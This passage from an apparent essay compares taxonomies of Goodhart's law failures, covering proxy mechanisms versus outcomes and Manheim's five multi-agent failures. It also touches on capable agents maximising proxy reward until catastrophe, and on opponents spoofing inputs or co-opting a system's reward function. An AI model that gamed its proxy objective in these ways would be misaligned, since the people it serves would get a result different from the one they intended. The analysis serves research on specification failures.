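An outcome does not reveal how the proxy failed. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations, a developer chooses among 100,000 recommendation algorithms using a metric that underestimates how addictive the recommended content is. The metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, yet the algorithm that scores best on the metric has a goal value of only 986, while the highest goal value available is 56,539. This is strong Goodhart, and the developer could prevent it by estimating addictiveness correctly. The same label would apply if the enormous errors had come from clerical mistakes.

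Each of the three mechanisms can in fact lead to each outcome, as these versions of the tutoring example illustrate:

| Mechanism | Optimising harder still helps | It makes no difference | It does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The noise is normal | The noise is exponential and ability is bounded | The noise has a heavy tail |
| Extremal | Above 80, each extra point means less extra ability | Above 80, extra points mean no extra ability | Above 80, higher scores go with lower ability |
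| Causal | The district makes all pupils read more at home | The district adds points to every score | The district replaces reading lessons with practice on old papers |

Knowing the mechanism is not enough to predict the outcome either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that Manheim and Garrabrant's types do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

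Outcomes are still useful for deciding how hard to optimise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, because the gap between proxy and intent is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. It recommends limiting optimisation, since developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. The lack of any guarantee of a better result is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the gap has a heavy tail.

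*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) sorts outcomes by the agent's capability and the number of bits that specify its proxy. It proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomical. But for any number of bits, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent do better than the current level. This "Goldilocks' Law" supports limiting capabilities, but again it doesn't identify what is wrong with a particular proxy.

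Some researchers are now adding causality to this theory. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi find that a system that learns without accounting for causal structure can end up misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish three structures: the familiar hidden common cause, a new one they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work.

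### Manheim's five multi-agent failures

Manheim's list covers failures that involve several agents, a wider field than the original adversarial type. It has five entries:

- Accidental steering: agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. For example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.
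- Coordination failure: agents get in each other's way even though their goals are compatible.
- Adversarial misalignment: an opponent seeks out situations that the victim's model handles badly, as when a chess program picks the openings its rival plays worst.
- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence, for instance by posting fake reviews or discouraging unhappy customers from writing real ones.
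- Goal co-option: an opponent controls a computer that the victim runs or relies on, and changes its reward function, data or output.

Manheim uses one model to explain how coordination can fail without hostility. Suppose two tutoring companies have $10,000 each and bid for classrooms, which a school divides in proportion to their bids. If both bid $4,000, each gets half the rooms and has $6,000 left for teaching. If both bid $1,000, each still gets half the rooms but has $9,000 left, so the higher bids benefit neither the companies nor their pupils.

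In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim intended the list to be exhaustive and free of overlaps, but was not sure that it was either. The paper that followed calls the list "conceptually complete", but with at least three limitations. Most of the examples have only two agents, and adding more might produce more specific kinds of failure. The list leaves out factors that make failures worse, such as the feedback that occurs when a crime-prediction system sends more police to an area and then learns from the extra crime they record. It also excludes problems that do not directly involve overoptimising a metric, such as biased training data.

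Manheim argues that all five failures occur because agents' models do not fully account for other agents. That gives the failures a common cause, but does not prove that there are exactly five kinds. The paper also refers to the "completeness" of its list of single-agent failures without proving it.

The boundaries between types also moved between the post and the paper. The post put the 2018 model of Campbell's law, in which an agent exploits the regulator's metric for its own ends, under goal co-option. The paper puts a slightly adapted version under adversarial misalignment and limits goal co-option to opponents who control the victim's systems. By Nickerson and colleagues' standards, a change like this is a reason for another round of checks.

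If one company's chatbot fills the web with mistakes and another company's model learns from them, the evidence is false, but nobody meant to deceive anyone, so the case does not fit well under input spoofing. It can fit under accidental steering if we read that category broadly. A broader category makes the claim of completeness easier to defend, but it also makes the label less useful to the second company, which needs to clean its training data.

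### Coverage or diagnosis?

The most useful diagnosis of a Goodhart failure may apply to only one case. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The post draws a simplified causal diagram in which the nails' economic value depends on their number, size and strength. The diagram shows that the planners should also have measured size and strength, which they could not have learned from the labels "strong Goodhart" or "an error of structure". But the same diagram would not help a hospital or a school decide what to measure.

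The same post argues that there is no Goodhart effect without substantive assumptions about how the proxy and the goal are related. Any list that describes mechanisms has to rely on such assumptions, and a new case can violate them. A list that assumes less, such as the three outcomes, can avoid that risk but gives less guidance on repairs.

Which list is better depends on its purpose. Nickerson and colleagues recommend deciding who will use a taxonomy, and for what, before choosing its categories. A developer deciding whether to keep training a system needs to know whether more optimisation is likely to help or do harm, while an engineer repairing the metric needs to know whether it failed because of noise, unfamiliar conditions or an intervention.

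Both could also keep an "anything else" category for cases that do not fit. It would not explain these cases, but it would keep people from forcing them into the wrong type. If several of them turn out to share a mechanism and a remedy, they are good evidence for a new type.
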